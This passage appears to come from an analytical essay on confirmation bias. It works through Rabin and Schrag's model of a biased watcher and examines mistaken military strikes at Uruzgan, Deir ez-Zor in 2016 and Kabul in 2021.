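
The researchers focused on trials where the true average was close to the line, so the evidence favoured neither side much. Discs consistent with a person's choice affected the final estimate more than discs inconsistent with it. In other trials, participants received a cue that was right 75 per cent of the time instead of making a choice. The cue had a similar but weaker effect, so people gave extra weight to evidence for a judgment they had made themselves.

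The effect lasted only two discs, or about a third of a second, so it cannot by itself explain a mistake that lasted hours. The Uruzgan crew kept restating their judgment, and each restatement might have acted like a new choice, but Park and colleagues did not test repeated choices.

They also recorded the magnetic fields produced by the participants' brains. Activity in the parietal cortex, which helps to process where things are, carried as much information about the discs that disagreed with a participant's choice as about those that agreed. But the participants used less of the contrary information in their final estimates.

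Other researchers place the bias earlier. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) describes work suggesting that a choice directs attention, which strengthens the brain's response to matching evidence and suppresses its response to other evidence. If a watcher's brain never properly registered a small figure by the SUV, asking him to think again will not help, and somebody has to replay the video. A well-timed question might be enough if his brain registered the figure but he gave it no weight. Park and colleagues favour this second possibility, but their statistical evidence for it was weaker when people chose for themselves than when they followed a cue.

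### A model of a biased watcher

Rabin and Schrag's model shows what happens when a bias like this operates over a long series of observations. The truth is one of two possibilities, here "hostile" or "civilian". A watcher receives a series of signals, each of which points to the truth with probability θ. The signals would be pure noise if θ were one half and perfectly reliable if it were one.

When the watcher thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, he reads every signal correctly. Once he favors one, he still correctly reads signals that support it, but each signal that conflicts with it has a probability q of being misread as support. He is unaware of these misreadings and otherwise revises his belief exactly as probability theory requires.

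Suppose the people on the screen are civilians, but the watcher believes they are hostile. His next signal can look hostile in two ways. It may really point the wrong way, which has a probability of 1 − θ. Or it may point to "civilian", with probability θ, and he may misread it, with probability q. Adding the two gives:

chance that the next signal looks hostile = (1 − θ) + qθ

If this is more than one half, he will see more support for his false belief than evidence against it, and the belief will tend to grow:

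(1 − θ) + qθ > 1/2

qθ > θ − 1/2

q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

If signals are right 60 per cent of the time, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.2, or about 0.17, so a watcher who misreads more than one in six contrary signals will tend to become surer of a false belief. The threshold rises to 0.44 for signals that are right 90 per cent of the time and falls to 0.09 for those that are right 55 per cent of the time. The same bias can therefore sustain a mistake when the picture is poor, even if it would do no lasting harm when the picture is sharp.

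The rest of the example uses θ = 0.6 and q = 0.3. When the watcher wrongly believes "hostile", the next signal looks hostile to him with probability 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. When he rightly believes "civilian", the next signal looks civilian to him with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72.

His opinion depends only on how many more signals he thinks he has seen for one side than for the other. Each extra signal in that lead multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the lead grows by one with probability p, where p is more than one half, and otherwise shrinks by one, a standard result about random walks gives a lead of one a (1 − p)/p chance of ever returning to zero. For a lead of three, the chance is that fraction cubed.

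A watcher who starts undecided gets a misleading first signal 40 per cent of the time, which puts him one signal into the wrong belief. His chance of ever becoming undecided again is then 0.42/0.58, or 0.724, so his chance of never doing so is 0.276. The other 60 per cent of the time, his first signal is accurate. His chance of ever becoming undecided again is then 0.28/0.72, or 0.389, so his chance of never doing so is 0.611.

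- Believes "hostile" and never returns to even: 0.4 × 0.276 = 0.110
- Believes "civilian" and never returns to even: 0.6 × 0.611 = 0.367

In the remaining cases he returns to even odds and starts again with the same chances. The share of watchers who end up permanently convinced of "hostile" is therefore 0.110 / (0.110 + 0.367), or about 23 per cent.

Suppose he starts with a suspicion equal to a lead of three signals. He then puts the odds that the people are hostile at 1.5³, or 3.375 to one, a probability of 77 per cent. His chance of ever returning to even odds is 0.724³, or 0.380, so 62 per cent of such watchers never do. Of the 38 per cent who do, 23 per cent later become certain that the people are hostile anyway, which adds another 9 per cent. In total, about 71 per cent end up certain that the civilians are hostile, however long they watch.

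If q is zero, a signal looks hostile to him only 40 per cent of the time. The false lead of three then disappears after 15 signals on average, and he always reaches the right conclusion eventually. The table gives the results for other values of q, with θ still at 0.6.

| Chance of misreading a contrary signal (q) | Ends certain of "hostile" after starting even | Ends certain of "hostile" after starting at 77% |
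|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 95% |

When q is 0.3, long watching still does some good, because 29 per cent of the watchers who start with the wrong suspicion eventually lose it. But those who return to even odds do so after only about 19 signals on average. After that, few of the others will change their minds. In every hundred further signals, a typical watcher counts about 16 more for the wrong suspicion than against it, which multiplies the odds they give it by more than 600.

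The order of the signals also affects how far a watcher's judgment can be trusted. A watcher who thinks he has seen three hostile signals and two civilian ones will put the odds of "hostile" at 1.5 to one, whichever came first. Rabin and Schrag compare his odds with those of an outsider who knows about his bias. If the three hostile signals came first, he may have misread the second or third, and with the numbers used here the outsider would put the odds at only 1.03 to one. If the two civilian signals came first, he reached "hostile" despite his bias, and the outsider would put the odds at 1.8 to one. A watcher who has changed his mind is therefore more credible than one with the same tally who never has. The Uruzgan crew did not change its view of the convoy between the first sighting and the strike.

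In the experiments with analysts, people mostly gave contrary evidence too little weight and seldom misread it, which suggests an important change to the model. Rabin and Schrag expect much the same results if the watcher overlooks contrary signals instead of misreading them. The general pattern holds, but the threshold doubles, to q > 2 − 1/θ. At θ = 0.6 the threshold is one third, so a watcher who overlooks 30 per cent of contrary signals will eventually find the truth. However, he needs 150 signals on average to lose the false lead of three, ten times as many as an unbiased watcher, and a crew may well have fired by then.

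The values of 0.6 and 0.3 are illustrations, not measurements of any drone crew. People also differ in how they interpret unclear signals. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues studied clients choosing between financial advisers. They tested a related model, in which people with limited memories use unclear signals to confirm what they already think. Almost two thirds of the participants made choices consistent with it.

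### Looking for what one expects

Some psychologists object that much of what is called confirmation bias is sensible. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha coined the term "positive test strategy" for checking cases where a hypothesis predicts a "yes". They argued that this is often a good way to find out that the hypothesis is wrong, and Cheikes and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be the only way.

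Testing a guess with examples that fit it exposes some mistakes but not others. In a classic experiment published in 1960, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 1, 3, 5. The answer was always yes, because the real rule was any three ascending numbers. If the rule had been "even numbers that go up by two", the answer to 1, 3, 5 would have been no, which would have shown them their mistake.

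Looking for weapons was a positive test of the belief that the convoy was hostile. Rifles were a poor test because travellers in Uruzgan carried them too. A mortar would have been a better one. Suppose watchers would spot a mortar in one of every five Taliban assault parties, but in only one of every 200 parties of travellers. Finding one would multiply the odds that the convoy was hostile by 40, while finding none would multiply them by about 0.8. The JTAC was right to ask for this search. The crew went wrong after finding no mortar, when they began to discuss whether the passengers might be sitting on one.

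Rabin and Schrag think the evidence shows that people usually do not realise how little an easy test has taught them. They accept that there is no bias when people do realise this.

*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) contains a mathematical argument that goes further than Klayman and Ha's. Suppose someone can choose which evidence to collect and wants to make as few errors as possible. If they think two possibilities are equally likely, they should choose neutral evidence. The more strongly they already believe one possibility, the more their choice of evidence should favor it, until it is fully one-sided when they are nearly certain.

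This is a defence of choosing evidence in line with one's beliefs, but not of misreading it afterwards, which is what q measures. It also assumes that the goal is to minimise the total number of errors, which treats all errors as equally bad. Someone deciding whether to kill the people in three vehicles has reason to look for the evidence most likely to reveal a mistake, even if other evidence would make errors slightly rarer overall.

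### When the first suspicion is reasonable

Another objection is that the watcher who starts at 77 per cent may have good grounds for his suspicion, as the team at Khod did.

Suppose the 77 per cent is accurate, so that 77 of every 100 such convoys are hostile and 23 are civilian. In the model, a watcher with q = 0.3 will eventually become certain that 92 of them are hostile, and he will be right about 76 and wrong about 16. Attacking all 100 without watching would have hit 23 civilian convoys, so watching spares seven. But a commander who started with odds of about three to one that a convoy was hostile now hears that the watcher is certain, even though about one in six of the convoys the watcher judges hostile is civilian.

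The error comes from using the suspicion a second time, to interpret each new signal. Rabin and Schrag illustrate this with a story from the philosopher Karl Popper, who in 1919 described a case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler immediately explained it with his own theory, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience. He suspected that Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the light of the ones before it. The Predator pilot's 200 or so sightings of cylindrical objects may have built up in much the same way.

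### Training and stakes

Most of these experiments tested students or volunteers with nothing at stake, whereas drone crews are trained and lives depend on their work. Training does seem to reduce the bias somewhat. In the battleship experiment, the correlation between people's confidence and their rating of later evidence was 0.23 among those with experience of intelligence work and 0.47 among the others. Experience did not remove the bias, though, and Tolcott and colleagues found it in serving Army analysts doing a realistic version of their own job.

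Weather forecasters show that experts can do much better than this. By 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler had compared years of American forecasts with the weather that followed. When forecasters gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rained close to 70 per cent of the time. But forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. A crew that watches a truck for hours and then moves on may never learn who was in it, so it cannot easily improve through practice.

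Training can also supply the wrong belief, as the primary screener's did about the dawn prayer.

Higher stakes do not reliably make people more careful with evidence. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo gave students and 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse evidence for both sides of a case and asked which side was ahead. According to Newswise, 85 per cent of the prospective jurors distorted new evidence to support the side they already favoured, compared with 75 per cent of the students, and the jurors' distortion was about twice as large. The researchers attributed the difference to the stronger beliefs the jurors arrived with. The jurors' verdicts had no consequences, so the experiment shows the effect of conviction better than the effect of stakes. In a 1977 study that did add stakes, people who bet money on their answers remained just as overconfident.

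None of these experiments reproduced the fear of letting soldiers die. That fear probably strengthened the first suspicion in Uruzgan, and in the model, a watcher who starts with a stronger suspicion is less likely to give it up.

### What the model leaves out

In Rabin and Schrag's model, every signal has the same strength, so no single signal can overturn a belief. A single piece of real evidence sometimes can, as when the helicopter crews saw brightly coloured clothing. A belief that seems fixed may therefore persist through hundreds of poor glimpses but change after one clear view.

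The watcher in the model also takes whatever signals arrive, whereas a sensor operator chooses where to point the camera. That choice could strengthen a wrong first judgment, as it did when the operator kept the camera on the pickup after the screeners had reported children in the SUV. But in a later experiment, Tolcott's team found that analysts who could pick which reports to see paid more attention to contrary evidence than analysts who simply received them.

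The model's most serious limitation for drone surveillance is that its signals are independent of one another. Suppose a watcher sees the same long object on the same man ten times. If he treats these as ten separate signals with θ = 0.6, he will multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and reach 58 to one. Ten sightings of the same stick amount to only one signal, so the odds should be 1.5 to one. He can make this mistake without misreading anything. Reports from different people can overlap in the same way, as when the Uruzgan screeners agreed about a possible rifle that the crew had pointed out to them.

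For the same reason, the reassuring result for q = 0 does not always apply. An unbiased watcher eventually finds the truth because his misleading signals occur by chance, and further observations outweigh them. If the camera cannot distinguish women from men, or stays on a vehicle that carries only men, the same error affects every observation and more watching will not remove it.

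## Deir ez-Zor, September 2016: Syrian soldiers taken for Islamic State fighters

On 17 September 2016, aircraft from the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark bombed a group of armed men outside Deir ez-Zor, a city in eastern Syria, for about an hour. The US-led coalition had watched the men for at least a day and believed they belonged to the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIS). They were on the side of the Syrian government, which, like the coalition, was fighting Islamic State. The coalition had no troops there to protect, so the strike was not shaped by fear for troops on the ground, as the Uruzgan strike had been.

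The Syrian army was under siege in the part of the city it held and depended on the airfield there for supplies. The coalition ran its air war from the Combined Air Operations Center in Qatar, under Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian of the US Air Force. He appointed Brigadier General Richard Coe to investigate the strike. Pellerin reports in *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* that Coe's team interviewed more than 70 people and read more than 250 pages of written testimony.

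The command released a four-page summary on 29 November, and Coe briefed reporters by telephone. The summary is heavily redacted, and nobody has published a transcript of what the people watching said to one another, so the public record is much thinner than for Uruzgan.

### From one vehicle to a whole camp

On 16 September a drone observed a tunnel entrance, two tents and a group of men at a site about three kilometres southwest of the airfield. The New York Times' *‘Unintentional’ Human Error Led to Airstrikes on Syrian Troops, Pentagon Says* (2016) gives the number of men as 10, and the journalist Gareth Porter's *US strikes on Syrian troops* gives it as 14, though both used the same summary. The drone then followed a vehicle to two other sites nearby, which had tunnels, defensive positions, tanks and armoured personnel carriers.

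Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces* dates the start of the tracking a day earlier, to 15 September. Whichever date is right, the coalition watched for far longer than the Predator's crew had watched the convoy in Uruzgan.

Analysts decided early on that the vehicle belonged to Islamic State. Coe attributed this to how its occupants behaved, but the Pentagon kept some of the reasons for the misidentification secret. When the vehicle reached a camp, the people there treated its occupants "with deference", and the analysts concluded that the whole camp was Islamic State.

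A respectful welcome suggests that visitors and hosts are on the same side, but it doesn't show which side, because Syrian soldiers would also welcome a Syrian officer. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the right conclusion depends on what the analysts already knew about the camp.

Suppose they are 80 per cent sure that the vehicle belongs to Islamic State, and that the welcome proves the camp is on the same side. If they know nothing else about the camp, they should be 80 per cent sure about it too. But suppose they know that the army usually holds that ground, and would have given the camp only a 10 per cent chance of being Islamic State before the vehicle arrived. The welcome leaves two possibilities:

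- Vehicle and camp are both Islamic State: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- Vehicle and camp are both on the government's side: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The chance that they are Islamic State is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent. In this case the welcome should have made the analysts doubt that the vehicle belonged to Islamic State. Instead, they concluded that the camp did too, and apparently never considered whether what they saw there was evidence against their identification of the vehicle.

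The coalition could have found out more about who held the area. Porter cites Fabrice Balanche, a French expert on Syria, who said the army had held its base on the nearby Thardeh mountain continuously since March. The coalition had rarely operated around Deir ez-Zor but knew that both sides had forces there, and its classified map of who held what supported the strike. According to the summary, the operations center also had a map from another intelligence agency that contradicted this one, but the officials who chose the target said they had not known about it. The investigators criticised them for discussing "what could be seen on the ground" at the expense of what the coalition already knew.

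### Clothes, flags and a tank

The men wore a mixture of traditional, civilian and military-style clothing, and the analysts saw no flags or unit markings. Coe said this helped make them look like Islamic State fighters. A former US intelligence analyst told Porter that the idea of telling the two sides apart by their clothes "sounds completely bogus", because he had seen pictures of Syria's Republican Guards in the field without regular uniforms. If he is right, the clothes were weak evidence at best. The analysts could not identify the men by their weapons either, since both sides were armed.

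About half an hour before the attack, someone called the operations center to report a "possible flag" in one of the two target areas. Oakford (2016), writing for the monitoring group Airwars, quotes the summary's explanation that nobody acknowledged the call because of "task saturation and target fixation", meaning that people were too busy and too intent on the target. The planners had counted the absence of flags as a reason to think the men were Islamic State fighters, so they needed to find out whose flag this was. The flag might not have helped the men on the ground, because Islamic State flew flags too.

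The tank was better evidence that the men were not Islamic State fighters. An intelligence analyst watching the video from elsewhere had never seen the group use one, and typed in a chat room, "What we're looking at can't possibly be ISIL." He was too confident. According to Air Force Times (2016), others at the operations center had recently seen Islamic State take a tank from the Syrian army in the same area, and Coe thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that this one had been captured too.

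The captured tank was a good answer to the analyst's claim that Islamic State could not have one, but it did not show that Islamic State was as likely to have one as the army was. The planners therefore still had a reason to doubt their identification. If one in ten Islamic State positions around the city had a tank, compared with half of the army's, the likelihood ratio would be 0.2, and odds of 4:1 that the camp belonged to Islamic State would fall to 0.8:1.

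### What happened to the analysts' doubts

The Air Force station that analysed the drone's video also raised concerns, both before and after the strike's approval, that the men could not be Islamic State. According to the summary, these concerns did not reach the head of the targeting team or the officer with authority to approve the attack.

Reports of Coe's briefing differ on whether the chat message reached the decision-makers. Stars and Stripes reported that nobody relayed it to them, because other analysts had already concluded that the men were Islamic State. The Washington Times (2016) reported that it reached mission commanders after they had approved the operation, just before the first bombs fell. "The timing was a bit unfortunate," Coe said. If the Washington Times account is right, the commanders could still have postponed the attack, and nothing in the published findings suggests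 that waiting would have endangered anyone.

The screeners' doubts about the Uruzgan convoy's route also never reached the person who could act on them, but in that case a crew member had disputed them. At Deir ez-Zor, the message seems to have failed mainly because its readers thought the question was already settled.

The targeting process made this easier. The coalition normally used one of two methods. Deliberate targeting takes days or weeks and is meant for fixed targets, which planners can check thoroughly. Dynamic targeting is quicker and meant for targets that may soon disappear, but Coe said it puts more emphasis on considering other interpretations as events unfold. The planners began with the deliberate method and switched to something closer to the dynamic one after seeing the vehicle's occupants mix with other groups. Coe called the result a hybrid and said it had allowed the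 planners "to not fully and critically second-guess their conclusions".

The hybrid lacked both the time allowed by the first method and the live questioning used in the second. According to Porter, the investigators thought the switch was improper because the positions were plainly defensive and were not about to move. According to the summary, it was also unclear who had the authority to decide on the switch.

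### The attack and the telephone call

Before attacking, the coalition used a telephone hotline to warn Russia, the Syrian government's ally. The line was meant to prevent accidents between coalition and Russian aircraft, and the coalition had never before used it to announce a strike. The caller said the target was nine kilometres south of the airfield, when he should have said nine kilometres south of the city. The two target areas were about three and six kilometres from the airfield.

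Because of the mistake, the coalition may have missed its best chance of a warning. Porter quotes Coe as saying that if the Russians had been given the right location, they "would have warned us". In The Hill's *US military blames September strike against Syrian forces on human error*, Coe says only that a warning was possible.

The bombing began at 13:55 GMT. NPR's *Pentagon Finds Human Errors Led To Strikes On Syrian Government-Aligned Troops* (2016) gives the summary's timings for what followed. At 14:25 a Russian officer called the hotline to say that the coalition was hitting Syrian forces, but he wanted to speak to his usual contact, who was away from the phone. He did not give the message to the American colonel who had answered, and the message took 27 minutes to get through. The coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes during that delay, and stopped at 14:56, four minutes after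 the message arrived.

The summary blames the Russian caller for waiting, but both sides had come to rely on one man being near his desk.

In total, the aircraft released 34 precision-guided weapons and fired 380 rounds from 30 mm cannon. Coe said the attack would have continued if the Russians had not called. For an hour, people had kept watching and aiming at the men and their vehicles without correcting the mistake, until the Russians, who knew whose soldiers were there, corrected it.

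The investigators could not visit the site. They used video and other overhead surveillance to confirm 15 deaths, and thought dozens more were likely. Russia said 62 soldiers were killed and more than 100 wounded, while press reports put the count by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, at 80 to 90 dead. Media close to the Syrian government named 12 senior officers among the dead, but Oakford reports that Airwars found earlier death notices for all of them. The earlier notices discredit those names but not the higher totals, since 15 was only the number investigators could count from the air.

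### Coe's explanation and recommendations

Coe's investigation named confirmation bias, which the published findings on Uruzgan did not. U.S. Air Forces Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) lists it with "improper labeling" and "invalid assumptions" as reasons analysts labelled the men early and then kept misidentifying them. In the Washington Examiner's *Probe faults ‘confirmation bias’ for mistaken US and coalition bombing of Syrian-aligned*, Coe says these factors affected what the planners saw and led people to miss contradictory information or not share it. Dawn's *Big blunders behind botched US-led strike in Syria in September* reports that he also spoke of "group think".

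The summary nevertheless called the identification reasonable and "supported by the weight of the information available" to the coalition's commanders. This is consistent with the finding of bias if the bias arose before the information reached the officer who approved the strike. Others had labelled the vehicle, extended the label to the camp and failed to pass on the doubts, so he may have judged fairly from what he received. In that case, asking him to think harder would have made little difference.

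Coe found no misconduct and no breach of the laws of war, and the command disciplined nobody. He recommended a review of the hybrid process, better sharing of information among analysts, a better way for the operations center to learn from its mistakes, and faster use of the hotline. The planners at Deir ez-Zor had no "red team" of officers whose job is to argue against the prevailing view of the intelligence, and Stars and Stripes reports that Coe also wanted such teams.

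The hotline reform was the easiest to make, and Coe said it was already in place. It could limit the damage from a similar mistake, but only where Russia knew who was on the ground. The review of the hybrid process dealt with an earlier cause, and it mattered more because the investigators expected this kind of targeting to become more common.

### The claim that the strike was deliberate

Syria and Russia said the coalition had attacked the soldiers on purpose. "You don't commit a mistake for more than one hour," said Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. The strike came during a ceasefire that the United States and Russia had negotiated, and Syria declared the truce over two days later. Russia said the bombing had helped Islamic State capture more territory.

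Porter makes the most detailed case for this view, starting with a motive. The United States and Russia were to set up a joint centre to coordinate air strikes if the ceasefire held for seven days. The US defence secretary, Ashton Carter, had strongly opposed this plan, and four days before the attack Harrigian had declined to commit to working with the Russians. His operations centre then gave Russia the wrong location, overlooked warnings about the target and abandoned the normal procedure.

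Some officials disliked the agreement, but that does not show that any of them ordered an attack to wreck it. The overlooked warnings do little to distinguish a deliberate attack from a mistake, because planners who sincerely believed the soldiers were Islamic State fighters would have overlooked them too. Porter also argues that blaming confirmation bias implies that the planners wanted to justify something they had already decided to do, but this is a misunderstanding, because the bias requires only an existing belief.

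Assad's argument from the length of the attack is weak for a similar reason. The observers in Uruzgan held their mistaken belief for much longer, and the bombing at Deir ez-Zor produced no evidence of whose soldiers were being hit.

The call to Russia is hard to explain if the attack was deliberate. The coalition had never announced a strike this way before, so planners with something to hide could have said nothing. Porter reads the false location as a deception, but confusing the airfield with the city while getting the distance right looks like an ordinary slip. The coalition also stopped within minutes of learning who the men were. Plotters would have had to enlist or deceive three allied air forces, and the report had a second author whose name the Americans withheld as "foreign government information".

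Coe was not fully independent. Harrigian commanded the center that made the mistake, appointed Coe to investigate it and received his report. Coe had held authority to approve strikes in the same campaign the year before, and may have sympathised with officers doing his old job. Most of his findings remain classified, so outsiders cannot rule out that he missed or left out something important. Still, a mistake explains the known facts much better than a deliberate attack does.

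### A mistake without an ambush

The observers in the Uruzgan case were afraid for the soldiers at Khod, and it is unclear whether they would have made the same mistake without that fear. At Deir ez-Zor nobody was expecting an ambush, and the targets were dug in. Yet people again kept an early label through a long period of observation and took ambiguous details as support for it, so this kind of failure can happen without fear for one's own side.

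Some time pressure remained. The command's statement refers to "the compressed timeline that defines a dynamic strike", and the summary describes staff too busy to acknowledge a call. But the coalition had created most of this pressure by changing the process. Unlike the soldiers at Khod, who could not choose when the Taliban might attack, the planners in Qatar could have waited another day to find out whose camp it was.

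The two cases cannot show how much fear adds to the risk. Coe said the people involved "get it right far more often than not", but he gave no figures for how often they had watched a similar camp and correctly left it alone. Investigators usually examine strikes that go wrong. If a planner notices the tank, checks the map and cancels an attack, there is normally no inquiry, so the public record contains few cases in which somebody corrected a mistaken label in time.

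## Kabul, August 2021: following an aid worker's car

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans outside the city's airport. Three days later, an American drone fired a missile at a car that US forces believed would carry the next bomb. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old employee of Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. The missile killed him and nine of his relatives. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (2021) lists them as three of his children, aged 20, 16 and 10, his cousin Naser, and five younger children, one of them two years old.

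General Kenneth McKenzie, head of U.S. Central Command, admitted on 17 September that the strike was a mistake. The transcript of his briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) gives the fullest official timeline of the surveillance. There is no equivalent of the Uruzgan transcript, so much less is known about how individual observers reasoned.

### The house and the car

In the two days before the strike, intelligence indicated that ISIS-K planners were using a particular compound in Kabul. In the final 36 hours, commanders at the airport and the strike cell (the team that directed the drones and decided when to fire) received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some conflicting. A white Toyota Corolla appeared repeatedly in these reports. On the morning of 29 August the strike cell had as many as six Reaper drones watching the compound, and at 08:52 a white Corolla drove up to it.

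Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan and often appears in threat reports. The model and colour therefore did little to narrow the search, and suspicion of this Corolla depended almost entirely on the house.

McKenzie still believed in September that the strike cell had the right house because, he said, rockets were launched at the airport from there the day after the strike. Later in the same briefing he said the rockets came from "near" it, which is much weaker evidence about the people inside. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike that autumn and was more doubtful. Janes quotes him as saying he had no reason to question the intelligence, but that the step linking it to "that house, and that car" had probably failed.

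There may also have been a real plot involving another car. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* quotes Said admitting that American forces never picked up the Corolla they should have been following. McKenzie said they tracked many other people that day but followed Ahmadi most closely, because they had limited resources and thought he was a good lead.

In Uruzgan, the sensor operator chose to keep the camera on the pickup, which left the women and children in the other vehicles out of view. The Kabul observers had daylight, several drones and more analysts, so they could see far more of what their suspect did. But they too chose what to follow based on their first label, and extra cameras on Ahmadi's car could not show them that a different Corolla fitted the reports better.

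### Eight hours of errands

The times and sightings in the table come from McKenzie's briefing. Several of the innocent explanations come from Just Security, and some of the analysts' interpretations come from an investigation file released later, as reported by Common Dreams.

| Local time | What observers saw | How they read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | Two men get out at the suspect compound and receive a bag from a man there | Contact with ISIS-K; the bag matched intelligence about the airport bombing | Ahmadi collecting a laptop bag from his boss |
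| 09:05 | A third man gets in, carrying a bag | No separate reading published | Apparently a colleague on his way to work |
| 09:35 to 11:22 | The men enter a building, and later unload bags and jugs from the boot | Possibly an ISIS-K leader's delivery of supplies | A stop at the aid group's office |
| 12:11 to 13:27 | At least two men get out at another office building | No separate reading published | McKenzie did not say |
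| 14:00 to 15:47 | Back at the first office, several men load the boot | Explosives | Containers of water for Ahmadi's home |
| 16:11 to 16:39 | Three passengers get out, one at a time | Part of an "erratic route" meant to evade surveillance | Colleagues going home |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard and a man approaches it | A meeting with a co-conspirator | Ahmadi's home, and his cousin |

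The car spent four hours and 50 minutes of the eight hours at two office buildings. The strike cell apparently did not know that the first belonged to an American aid group. That fact was the best disconfirming evidence of the day. Getting it meant finding out whose building it was rather than interpreting a figure on a screen, much as the lawyer in Kandahar had asked how far the Uruzgan convoy was from Khod.

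Just Security suggests that the military either had no complete list of such places after twenty years in Kabul or had not entered this one in its no-strike system. In 2015, an American aircrew attacked a hospital in Afghanistan after a similar failure with a no-strike list, killing more than 40 people. A correct address would have given the bags, jugs and passengers an ordinary explanation, though it would not have cleared Ahmadi completely, since a plotter can work for a charity.

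At about 11:20, as the men were unloading the car, American forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The match must have seemed striking. Something similar had happened in Uruzgan, where intercepted talk of fighters getting into vehicles came in just as the passengers were boarding theirs.

Coincidences are likely when reports arrive this often. Sixty reports in 36 hours is one every 36 minutes. Suppose they arrived at random, one in five described something a car making deliveries might do, and observers would count a match if such a report came within five minutes of any of eight stops or loadings. Such a report would then arrive every 180 minutes on average, and the eight ten-minute windows would cover 80 minutes. An innocent car would have about a 36 per cent chance of matching at least one report. The one-in-five figure is invented,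 but the match was clearly weaker evidence than it would have been on a day with fewer reports.

The containers are the clearest example of biased interpretation. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the New York Times used security camera footage to check the claim that Ahmadi had loaded explosives. He was filling containers with water because the supply at his home was unreliable. According to the investigation file, analysts had concluded that a package held explosives because of its "careful handling and size". People also handle laptops and heavy water containers carefully, so careful handling was weak evidence of explosives.

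The passengers' departures were just as ambiguous, because the driver could have been dropping off accomplices before an attack or taking colleagues home in the office car. Either journey would look erratic to someone who did not know where the passengers lived.

McKenzie said that the "cumulative force" of the day's intelligence, together with the car's position near the airport, had led to the decision to fire. But most of the observations looked suspicious only if the strike cell was right about the house. If it was wrong, it had seen a man collect a bag, go to work, load his car and drive home. The observations therefore should not have been added together as if they were independent evidence.

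### Whether the strike was rushed

McKenzie said that "this was not a rushed strike", since the cell had followed the car for eight hours and checked what it saw against the available intelligence. When reporters asked about future drone strikes in Afghanistan, he said this one was a poor guide because his forces had been under extreme time pressure and lacked the "luxury of time" to establish a pattern of life, the routine of a person or place over days or weeks.

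These claims conflict less than they seem to. The strike cell did not have several days to watch Ahmadi, which would probably have shown him going to the same office and coming home to the same children. But it did have time to ask about the office, which the car first reached more than seven hours before the strike. Said put more weight on the short timeline, which he thought made it hard to do the analysis that would have caught the error.

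The fear of another bombing was reasonable. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that everyone was "primed to look for another car bomb", and that such conditions encourage mental shortcuts. President Biden had also said publicly that another attack was likely. Unlike the planners at Deir ez-Zor, the strike cell could not safely have delayed its decision by a day. Its self-defence rules required "reasonable certainty" about the target, a lower standard than the "near certainty" required for many other American strikes.

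No American troops or local partners were outside the airport to take a closer look. McKenzie said the Taliban, who by then controlled the city, had supplied none of the intelligence.

### The last two minutes

At 16:51 the Corolla backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. The strike cell worried that the car could reach the perimeter within moments, and thought that hitting it while it was stationary would reduce the risk to bystanders. The crew had a missile set to explode inside the vehicle and fired it at 16:53.

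The strike cell reported two adult men, one in the car and one beside it. The man outside was Naser, a former US military contractor and a cousin of the driver, Ahmadi. The cell's mistaken suspicion of a house had led it to suspect the car and Ahmadi, and it then took Naser for a conspirator because he approached Ahmadi.

In his review, Said found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch. According to Just Security, he later told the New York Times that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before the launch. KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* quotes his conclusion that the strike cell "100% did not pick up on the children".

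In Newser's *2 Minutes Before Deadly Airstrike, a Child Could Be Seen*, Said describes the child as "100% not obvious" and says that a viewer would have to be "no kidding, looking for it". Hindsight makes such figures easier to see, as it did for the officers who replayed the Uruzgan video. But looking for children is one of the main purposes of a last look, so somebody should have been making the deliberate search that Said says was needed.

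The cell also seems to have been much more confident than its brief view justified. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that children are present in 80 per cent of family courtyards in Kabul late in the afternoon, and that busy observers notice them 30 per cent of the time when they are there. Out of 100 courtyards, 56 would have children who went unnoticed and 20 would have no children. An observer who has seen no children should therefore still put the chance that some are there at 56 in 76, or about 74 per cent. The chance stays high unless observers are very good at noticing children or have reason to think nobody lives there. An observer who took the courtyard for a bomber's hideout would start with a much lower figure than 80 per cent.

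The investigation file mentions a surveillance drone outside military control that may have had a better view. The New York Times identified it as the CIA's. Its operators saw children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. Just Security reports that the CIA's analysts were not in the same place as the strike cell, and that a communications breakdown kept their warning from arriving in time. In Uruzgan and Sangin, doubts got no further than the mission intelligence coordinator, whereas in Kabul the operators saw the children so late that even a working link might not have been fast enough.

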